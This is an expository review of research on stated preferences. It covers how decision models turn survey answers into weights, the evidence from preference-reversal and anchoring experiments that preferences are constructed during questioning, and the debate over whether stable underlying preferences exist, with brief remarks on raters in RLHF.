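# Stated preferences: how stable they are, how they are constructed, and how decision models should handle them

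## What does a decision model assume about the preferences it uses?

A stated preference is one that a person expresses in answer to a question, rather than one that an observer infers from what the person buys or does. Many public and commercial decisions depend on such answers. Health economists ask people how many years of blindness they would consider as good as one year in full health. Environmental economists ask what people would pay for cleaner air. Companies that build AI systems ask raters which of two replies is better, and train a separate model to predict their choices. In each case, an analyst turns the answers into numbers, and a formula based on those numbers ranks options that the respondents may never have seen.

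Psychologists have raised doubts about this practice since the late 1960s. People often seem to work out what they prefer as they answer, the form of the question affects their answer, and the same person may answer differently a week later. So it is unclear how detailed a model of someone's values these answers can support, and what a modeller should do when they cannot support much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. To state a preference, someone must call a policy better than another, not just good. An agent who ranks the two as equally good is indifferent between them. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express preferences, such as choosing, rating, ranking or pricing. Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*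 that we ask people which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. These questions probably get the same answer when the choice is between desserts, but they may not for a hospital's waiting-list policy, since a respondent can like one policy better because it would help her father and still think another would be better.

A value model gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) reports the standard result that such numbers exist if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. They are transitive if whoever ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot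 chocolate and hot chocolate to tea, no such numbers exist, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than hot chocolate's.

### From answers to weights

Most applied models go further and assume that the value of an option is a weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here vⱼ(a) is the score of option a on attribute j, and wⱼ is the weight given to that attribute. Morton compares weights to exchange rates, because a point on one scale is not worth the same as a point on another. In his example of a house purchase, the price can fall from £220,000 to £120,000 and the floor area can rise from 500 to 700 square feet. If the buyer values the extra space half as much as the saving, size gets half the weight of cost. If the houses ranged up to 2,000 square feet, the same buyer with the same tastes would give size a larger weight. Morton therefore calls the question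 "how important is size relative to cost?" meaningless, although people answer it readily.

Adding the parts up makes sense only if the value of a gain on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Morton gives the counterexample of a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but, once she has one, no longer cares much about the other. Health economists face the same problem with length and quality of life, so they multiply the two, since an extension of zero length is worth nothing however good the health.

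An analyst can ask for the weights directly, as in the house example, or can infer them from choices. The usual tool for inference is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, applied it to choices between kidney patients in this form:

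log-odds(A over B) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + βₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ)

Each β is a weight, and each bracket holds the difference between the two options on one attribute. When the weighted differences sum to zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option. A total of 1 means the person chooses A about 73% of the time, and a total of 3 means about 95%. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of the options but makes the choices more predictable, so the βs reflect both how the person trades off the attributes and how consistently they apply that trade-off.

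To fit the model, software searches for the weights that would make the recorded choices most probable. Analysts may also try several kinds of model and keep one. For Boerstler and colleagues, the best model of a participant's session was the one that most accurately predicted that session's choices. This ranking includes only the models they tested, and it scores them on answers already given. They warn that the participant may actually use a different model. For example, a person who always favours the patient with more dependents, and looks at drinking history only to break ties, can be hard to distinguish from one who adds up points with a heavy weight on dependents.

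### Three policies and one weight

Suppose a health authority must choose among three policies for allocating a scarce treatment. It gives each policy two scores from 0 to 10, one for life-years gained and one for fairness to those who have waited. Let w be the weight on life-years and 1 − w the weight on fairness.

| Policy | Life-years | Fairness | Value | Value at w = 0.65 | Value at w = 0.58 |
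|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Policy A ranks first when the weight w is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and the compromise C in between. The recommendation is therefore A if the fitted weight is 0.65 and C if it is 0.58.

It takes little to move the weight that far. Say the authority puts 60 questions to one respondent, each setting an option that is 4 points better on life-years against one that is 4 points better on fairness. Say also that the analyst fixes the βs at 0.5w and 0.5(1 − w). The log-odds of picking the life-years option are then 4w − 2. A respondent who picks it 39 times out of 60 gets a weight of 0.65, and one who picks it 35 times gets 0.58. Four answers separate the two policies. (A real survey would vary the questions and would have to estimate the factor of 0.5 as well,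 which adds uncertainty.)

The recommendation is sometimes less sensitive to a few choices. With 46 choices for life-years, the weight is about 0.80, and A still ranks first with four fewer. Near the threshold, a mistake also makes little difference to the model's score. At w = 0.65, choosing C instead of A loses half a point. However, Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care which of them gets a kidney, even though the person deciding may be close to indifferent between them.

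Decision analysts routinely check for this with sensitivity analysis, moving the weights through a range to see whether the ranking changes. Morton considers this step essential because, in his view, a model with conflicting objectives has no right answer to find. In the example, sensitivity analysis would show that the ranking changes at w = 0.6, but not whether the respondent has a weight at all.

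### What the route takes for granted

Turning 60 answers into a policy requires, first, that the preference existed before the question. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of research that suggests otherwise. He opened with an old joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, that illustrates three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that values exist like body temperature and people read them, perhaps with some error. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that people construct their values during elicitation. Slovic thinks this last view fits the research best, at least for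 complex and unfamiliar options.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the weights exist before a person decides. On one account, a person's overall preference follows from how she ranks the options on each aspect, once the aspects have their proper weights. On the rival account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Robert Nozick, reasons have no weights until the person assigns them by deciding: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." If Nozick is right, there was no w to estimate before the survey, and the fitted number would only summarise the 60 decisions.

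The route also assumes that equivalent questions reveal the same preference. Economists call this procedure invariance when the questions differ in the method of answering, and description invariance when they differ in wording. Slovic compares it to weighing two objects against each other on a pan balance or one at a time on a sliding scale, where both methods must show the same one to be heavier. In the policy example, the authority could ask people to choose between A and C, or ask how high a policy with no fairness would have to score on life-years to be as good as C. In the model that score is 6/w, so anyone who answers below 10 has a weight above 0.6 and should choose A. Experiments on preference reversals, in which the preferred option changes with how the question is asked, show that people often break such rules.

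A decision model also assumes that a preference will last until the decision is made. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a survey of doctors about whether to spread medical resources equally across hospitals or to treat as many patients as possible. One doctor favors equity one day and treating the most patients the next, though nothing relevant has changed. An authority that asked only once would record whichever answer the doctor gave that day, with no sign that the preference was unstable.

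Researchers who build such models have begun to state these conditions explicitly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists stable preferences that do not depend on the order of questions, a suitable class of models, and limited noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds similar assumptions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on raters' judgments. According to that paper, raters probably do have a settled view when one reply is plainly better than another, but this becomes less likely as questions become more abstract or contested.

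### Why two answers may differ

A respondent might prefer A to C on Monday and C to A on Friday. There are at least four possible explanations, and a decision model should handle them differently.

She may have made random errors, such as a slip of the finger or a lapse of attention. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by treating each answer as partly a matter of chance. If a respondent had a fixed 65% chance of choosing life-years on each question, the number of times she chose it would vary between sets of 60 questions with a standard deviation of about 3.7. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap of four answers that switched the policy. Asking more questions would reduce the error.

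Or she may have constructed both answers from whatever came to mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) developed this idea for political opinion in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They suppose that most people are torn on most political issues and respond from the ideas at the top of their heads. On Monday our respondent might have just read about a young patient, and on Friday about someone nine years on a waiting list. Her answers carry information, because both considerations matter to her. But asking more questions on Friday will only measure more precisely the mix of considerations she has in mind that day.

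She may also have no opinion. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe people who answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A respondent who answers 60 questions by tossing a coin will pick life-years about 30 times, which gives w = 0.5 and a recommendation of C by a full point. The fitted model then shows support for compromise when the respondent has no preference. With more varied questions and no fixed factor, an attentive analyst would see that both βs were close to zero, but an analyst who looked only at their ratio could miss this.

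Finally, she may have changed her mind for a reason, in which case Friday's answer should replace Monday's rather than be averaged with it. Choices alone rarely show which of the four has happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some participants in a study of repeated kidney-allocation choices relied on fewer patient attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been settling on what they think matters, and the paper concludes that telling these apart requires asking people for their reasons.

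Stability is also different from accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the survey's designers meant something else. She will pass any test of consistency while answering a different question from the one they intended. Nor does instability prove that a model has got someone wrong. A person who is indifferent between two patients may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and Boerstler and colleagues note that her underlying strategy could be the same both times.

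Even a stable weight can be hard to measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Participants differed stably in how much weight they gave to concrete features, above all length. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate each person's weights well. Participants' stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

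## What is the evidence that preferences are constructed during questioning?

The first strong evidence came from experiments on gambling. In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on bets depended mainly on the amounts they could win or lose. This suggested that, for some pairs of bets, the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) with pairs like the following.

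| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is its average gain per play over many plays. The two bets have almost equal expected values, and a person could sensibly prefer either, depending on how she feels about risk. But if she prefers the likely bet, she should ask at least as much to sell it as she asks for the long shot.

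In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The stakes were imaginary. In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay to buy each bet, a method that discourages extravagantly high prices. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They answered every question three times, and in the third round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

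The real-money experiment used a selling procedure that rewards honesty. The student names a price, and a roulette wheel then produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the student plays it. A student who names too high a price only misses offers they would have liked to accept.

In the table below, the third column gives the share of likely-bet choices in which the person priced the long shot higher. The last column gives the share of long-shot choices in which the person priced the likely bet higher.

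| Participants | Stakes and prices | Chose likely bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | Imaginary, selling | 83% | 6% |
| Students, second experiment | Imaginary, buying | 51% | 27% |
| Students, third experiment | Real, selling | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas gamblers | Real, selling | 81% | 10% |

Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the pattern. In the first experiment, students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Those who chose the bet more likely to win gave an average rating of about 3.1, whether or not the prices they later gave contradicted that choice.

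Lichtenstein and Slovic also worked out what careless answers alone would produce. Suppose a single true preference governs both tasks, a proportion p of these preferences favour the likely bet, and each task has its own error rate. Let a and d be the shares of answers in which choice and price agree on the likely bet and on the long shot, and let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then:

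p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

Whatever the proportion p, the left side cannot exceed 0.25. It is about 0.29 in the first experiment and also above 0.25 in the other two. Explaining the small excess by chance would require setting p at one half, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. In the first experiment, however, the expected kind made up 42.5% of all answers and the opposite kind 3.1%.

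After the real-money experiment, the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the inconsistency. For example, someone might prefer the likely bet but price it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $6, swaps it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3.50. She is $2.50 poorer and owns neither bet. Two students kept their answers. Another explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem."

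### Attempts to explain the effect away

Students playing for small sums may not take much care, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran a version at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and the players' own money. Forty-four people, including seven casino dealers, completed at least one game, with results ranging from a loss of $82.75 to a win of $83.50. They reversed their preferences about as often as participants in the first student experiment.

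The casino game also included unfavourable bets, each the mirror image of a favourable one, and players could pay the dealer to take them. If people price a bad bet by starting from the amount they could lose, they should pay more to escape the long shot than the other bet, even when they have just chosen the long shot. Players did this in 76% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, while the opposite reversal occurred in 20% of the remaining cases. This counts against the idea that players simply inflated their prices to gain an edge or because they enjoyed playing, since either habit would have made reversals on the bad bets less likely. However, the test is less clean than the one with favourable bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

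In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the worry that participants behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews their results. One group received a flat $7. The other played for money, with one task drawn at random at the end so that earlier winnings could not change anyone's attitude to risk. The flat-fee group contradicted 56% of its choices of the likely bet, and the group playing for money contradicted 70%. Grether and Plott also suspected that the words "selling price" made participants haggle out of habit. When they asked instead for the sum that would leave a participant indifferent between the cash and the bet, the rate barely changed.

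Other economists tried stronger measures, but reversals persisted. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues multiplied the face value of the bets by 100, though in play money that participants later exchanged for a share of a real prize fund. Their participants contradicted 45% of their choices of the likely bet, compared with 67% in Grether and Plott's study for the same four pairs of bets. Robert Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of participants, which seems to have reduced reversals. Telling participants the expected values reduced them further.

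Braga argues that the direction of the inconsistencies matters, not their total number. Someone can have a preference, try to act on it, and still make some random errors. But random errors should not run mainly in one direction, as the inconsistencies did in all these experiments.

### Why the answer depends on the question

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing produce different orderings, so that procedure invariance fails. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) describes an experiment, first published in 1990, that distinguished between these possibilities by adding a cash option. In the earlier example, a person chooses the likely bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If she is also offered a choice between $5 and each bet, her two answers can combine in four ways.

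| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the likely bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Circular preferences: likely bet over long shot, long shot over $5, $5 over likely bet |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot, asking $6 for a bet she gives up for $5 |
| Long shot | Likely bet | She underpriced the likely bet, asking $3.50 for a bet she keeps when she could have $5 |
| $5 | Likely bet | She did both |

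Participants reversed at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. Some economists had responded to the early experiments with theories that give up transitivity, but these would account for only the circular reversals. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and the remaining noncircular ones involved underpricing the likely bet. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's own choices. Slovic points out that this does not make the choice her true preference and the price a mistake.

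The leading explanation for why people overprice long shots is scale compatibility, which means that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone pricing a bet in dollars starts from the dollars she could win. For the long shot, she starts at $16 and must come down a long way to allow for the 67% chance of losing. Turning a probability into dollars takes effort, so she stops too early. For the likely bet, she starts at $4, which is already close to what the bet is worth. In the first student experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the likely bets and $3.56 above it for the long shots.

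If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues offered prizes such as a week of free cinema or a dinner for two, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals should also appear without gambling, as long as one attribute is in dollars. Tversky and colleagues asked people to compare $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but they put a higher cash value on the later one 75% of the time.

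Compatibility cannot be the whole explanation, since 24% is still a lot of reversals. A second cause affects choice itself. In 1975 Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until both were equally good, for example two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session he asked them to choose. If the options had really been equal, the choices should have been random, but people tended to pick the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic developed this into the prominence hypothesis, which holds that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, where people fill in a missing number to make two options equal.

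Their best-known example concerns road safety in Israel. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million. Programme Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents picked X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. A respondent who says that X would have to cost $30 million to be as good as Y should choose Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X.

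A ministry that fitted a value model to the choices would conclude that most people value preventing a casualty at more than $614,000. If it used the matching answers instead, it would conclude that hardly anyone does. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people choose by simple rules, such as taking the option that is best on the most important attribute, because these rules are easy to apply and defend. Matching requires people to trade one quantity against another.

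When environmental economists ask what people would pay for a public good, the answers also depend on how preferences are elicited. Julie Irwin and colleagues had participants compare cleaner air with a better computer. In 41% of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. People have nobler reasons to choose clean air, but they more readily think of a computer as having a price.

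Preferences also depend on whether people see the options together. A survival rate of 84% is hard to judge alone but easy to compare with 80%, whereas a painful symptom is easy to judge on its own. Psychologists call this explanation evaluability. Lemli and Landy (2025) tested it in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, using pairs of treatment programmes for a fictional cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients and the other spared them a symptom such as chest pain. Participants who saw the programmes side by side rated the more effective one as more ethical, while those who saw them one at a time rated the two about the same. Preferences therefore did not reverse, but a clear preference appeared only when people could compare the programmes. About half the participants failed a comprehension check, although including them did not change the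 result.

Slovic based his view that people construct preferences on this research, and he lists some of their methods: starting from a number and adjusting it, relying on the most prominent attribute, ignoring whatever the options share, or adding a new consideration that favours one option. The form of the question influences which method a person uses, so the resulting preference is labile, meaning it shifts easily with wording, order or occasion. With Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, Slovic concluded that people who design surveys of environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects." They recommended breaking a complex value into its parts and helping respondents combine them deliberately.

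### Moral judgments

Moral judgments, like the prices people put on bets, can depend on how people are asked for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) reported six studies, with 719 participants in total, using stories in which someone kills one person to save others. In one version the killing was direct and saved many people, and in the other it happened through an intervening mechanism and saved only a few. Which act participants judged morally better depended on whether they rated the acts, chose between them or filled in a missing number of lives.

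*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster from the same project, reports figures for an early set of these experiments. The direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect one saved 5. Participants who chose between the acts favoured the direct killing in 60% of story pairs, while the answers of those who did the matching task implied the same judgment in 92%. Participants who rated the two acts favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs, compared with 93% in a separate matching group. To check whether individuals contradict themselves, the researchers tested 134 students twice, about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching.

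The method had a large effect, changing about a third of the judgments. In these comparisons, though, the average participant leaned towards the direct killing under every method, sometimes only slightly. The order of the averages reversed when some participants saw only one version of each story and others saw both. Those who saw one version rated the indirect killing as better, by 1.32 to 0.13, while those who saw both rated the direct killing as slightly better, by 0.59 to 0.50. The reversal was statistically significant because the gap between the two acts changed so much, not because people who saw both had a clear preference.

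Lemli and Landy's cancer study used the same approach, with 138 students answering in two sessions at least 13 days apart. The students favoured the more effective treatment in 44% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 59% when matching, so the majority preference changed. Depending on the symptom, 24% to 33% of answers reversed in the expected direction and 13% to 22% in the opposite direction. Because answers reversed in both directions, some of the expected reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency, and the effect of the method is smaller than the 24% to 33% rate suggests. Students who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking reversed less often, but the correlation was modest (−0.25).

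The experiments show that the methods give different answers, but not which method better captures what people think. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, treat matching as the more reflective task. In their study of 115 people, matching produced more utilitarian judgments, meaning ones that gave more weight to the number of lives saved, and they take this as evidence of how reflection affects moral judgment. Scale compatibility could also explain the result. People give more weight to the number of lives when a question asks for a number of lives, just as they give more weight to dollars when it asks for dollars. Matching also pushes people to name a number that would make two killings equally right, even if they think no number could.

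### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

An analyst can catch a preference reversal by asking the same thing in two ways, but other kinds of construction leave answers that look consistent. In the six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that people's first valuations of familiar products and simple experiences depended strongly on an irrelevant number, or anchor, sometimes taken from their own social security number. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, and they offered more for something plainly better or larger.

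Suppose a low anchor leads one buyer to offer $10 for a bottle of wine, and a high anchor leads another to offer $20. Asked about a better bottle, the first offers $15 and the second $30. Both rank the bottles correctly and offer 50% more for the better one, so an analyst could learn from either buyer how the two wines compare. But whether a buyer would pay a shop's price of $18 for the first bottle depends on the anchor. A government that surveys people to find out whether cleaner air is worth its cost would have the same problem, because it needs to know how much they would pay, and that amount would depend on the anchor.

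MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the process as imprinting, in which a preference is malleable until the person makes a first decision and largely fixed afterwards. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a product did not weaken the effect, that market forces did not necessarily reduce it, and that it was not limited to cash prices. They conclude that even demand curves, which economists estimate from purchases, may not reveal consumers' true preferences.

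Attempts to repeat the anchoring experiments have had mixed results, and some found much weaker effects, so it is unclear how much an arbitrary number generally changes the prices people state. Even a weak effect matters when interpreting a survey. A respondent whose 60 answers fit together well may have had a settled value before the survey, or may have settled on one at the first question and stuck to it, and the model will fit well in both cases.

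### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments refute procedure invariance as a general assumption about how people answer, but they do not show that people make up every preference on the spot. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals, with nearly equal expected values and opposite strengths. Even so, choice and price agreed in 63% of cases in the real-money student experiment. When one option is much better than the other, a change of method needs a much larger effect to reverse the preference.

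Practice also makes people's answers more consistent. Braga describes an experiment by Harold Lindman in which participants' prices had moved closer to their choices by the sixth round. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets, and Collins and James (2015) credit these conditions with making reversals less common. Slovic, writing about an earlier version of that work and a similar study, says that reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Economists still disagree about whether the participants discovered what they had wanted all along or learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. A typical survey, however, offers no feedback or penalties and asks most questions only once.

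Familiarity probably matters too. Lemli and Landy note that people hold more steadily to judgments they have made many times, and they think their results apply mainly to treatments people have never had to consider. Slovic also had in mind decisions that people rarely face, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment.

In the earlier health authority example, attentive respondents should prefer a policy that is better on both life-years and fairness, however the authority asks. How it asks matters when it needs to know how many life-years a point of fairness is worth, a question few people have had to answer before taking the survey.

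## Is there a stable preference underneath the answers?

An answer shaped by the question may still draw on something stable. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want on almost any topic and an analyst only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have only basic values, such as caring about health or fairness, and must use these to work out an answer to each specific question. In between, people hold settled views of moderate complexity, which take them part of the way to an answer.

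The same person can have more settled preferences on some questions than on others. A commuter who has used two train lines for years knows which she prefers. If a survey asks what she would pay in extra tax to reduce flooding in another region, she probably has to work it out. An analyst who assumes she has an articulated value will record her first attempt as if it were her settled view. The opposite mistake is to walk her through the merits of each train line and talk her out of a preference she already had.

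Basic values can also stay the same while the answers change. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that constructing a preference is not irrational in itself. The usual tests of consistency assume that the options tell people nothing useful, but participants in experiments often choose between unfamiliar things. Someone who wants an ordinary camera but knows little about cameras might buy the middle one in any shop, for $200 in one and $400 in another. Her choices imply different values for the same features, even though she wanted an ordinary camera both times.

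### Does practice uncover a preference or create one?

The economist Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, thought such results mostly describe how beginners choose. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but do not at first know how to act on them in an unfamiliar setting. Their early choices are impulsive, and practice, incentives and feedback bring later choices into line with those preferences.

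People become more consistent with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people 15 sets of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. Participants could decline to choose, at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. When the analysis allowed for ties between lotteries, about a quarter of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions. About half of those people were indifferent between at least two lotteries, so some of their switching reflected indifference rather than instability.

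Practice without feedback may be enough to correct some inconsistencies but not others. In one version of the Allais paradox, people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both chances by four, so expected utility theory requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig cite an experiment by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which repetition reduced Allais violations only when participants saw the results of their choices.

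These findings fit Plott's hypothesis, but they also fit a rival account in which a participant adopts a rule in the second round, such as "take the best chance of winning", and then repeats it. Under both accounts, her choices become faster and more consistent. They predict different results when people practise in different ways. If the preference existed beforehand, the kind of practice should affect how quickly people find it, but not which preference they find.

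*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) takes a middle position: people construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. To test this with something nobody had shopped for, the researchers asked 84 students to choose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. The students first practiced in one of four ways: reading descriptions of noises, reading descriptions and hearing the noises, making easy choices in which one noise was plainly the worse deal, or making hard choices with trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices between new noises, hearing each one they picked, and divided 100 points among the noises to show which they preferred.

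Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student picked a noise she later scored below the alternative. Among students who had begun by hearing the noises, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. They fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices, and Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs had stabilised those students' preferences sooner. However, the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they compared. Students who had practised on easy choices were more confident in their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but no more consistent, so an analyst cannot rely on respondents' confidence to identify stable preferences.

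In another of their studies, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all six ovens. They chose an oven that they later rated below another in the set 60% of the time in the first half of the choices and 49% of the time in the second. Someone choosing at random would do this about 67% of the time if no two ovens had the same rating, so the students were still far from following a fixed ranking. The later choices may have matched the ratings better partly because less time passed before the students rated the ovens.

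Amir and Levav (2008) argue that practice may teach people how to choose in one context without teaching them what they prefer. For example, a shopper might be choosing between two laptops, one with a faster processor and one with more memory. The shop adds a decoy that is as slow as the second laptop and has less memory. The second laptop is now clearly better than the decoy, so the shopper can pick it without deciding how much speed she would give up for more memory. When the decoy is gone, she no longer has that reason to pick the second laptop.

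Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, found evidence against Amir and Levav's account. Students chose between two products in each of six categories, with or without a decoy. About five minutes later, they saw the original pairs again with a compromise option added between the two products. People who do not know which attribute matters more to them tend to pick the compromise, so the account predicts that the decoy group would pick it more often. They picked it less often, 31% of the time compared with 47% for students who had chosen without a decoy.

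Shen and Liu conclude that the decoy helped students learn how much each attribute mattered to them. But choosing between plain pairs also involves a trade-off, and it seems to have taught them almost nothing, since a small control group with no practice picked the compromise 49% of the time. The decoy also barely affected the first round of choices, in which students picked the product it was meant to favour 51% of the time with the decoy and 49% without it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a preference that a decoy creates will last. Earlier research on how long constructed preferences last is mixed. Shen and Liu cite one study in which the preferences lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes.

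People may also learn stable weights from experience while their choices still depend on context. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood asked online workers to choose between counting jobs, such as counting 16 shapes on each of three screens or 24 on each of two. In some rounds, the workers then had to do the job they picked. Adding a third job could change how they chose between the other two, even after they had done some of the work. The effects were the reverse of the usual ones, with a decoy making the similar but better job less popular. Computer simulations suggested that the workers had learned how much they minded each attribute but still judged the jobs relative to one another. A weighted sum would misdescribe their choices even with the right weights, because it gives each job the same value whatever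 else is on offer.

If preferences settle during a survey, the early answers describe a preference that the person no longer has. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who changed their preferences after the first few questions. With few attributes per option, a method that chose each question based on earlier answers recovered quickly. With many attributes and a drastic change, it did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

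### Preferences that wait for experience

A person who has never tasted mango may still be disposed to like it. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, calls such dispositions inherent preferences and argues that preference construction only partly hides them. A shopper may choose a medium pillow because it is the middle option, but how well she sleeps on it depends on her neck. Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when people experience a thing directly and have few reference points.

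*The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) summarises his complaint that psychologists in earlier research designed experiments to produce the largest effects, at the expense of realism, and so exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. The complaint has some merit, since most everyday choices are not as finely balanced as Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs of bets.

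In *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) reply that preferences can be both constructed and stable, because someone who works out her answer the same way each time will keep reaching the same answer. They add that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as their predictions about it, so sleeping on the pillow for a night is not a pure test of an inherent preference either. They also find the idea of an inherent preference unclear. It would explain very little if researchers could identify such a preference only after the person had liked the product.

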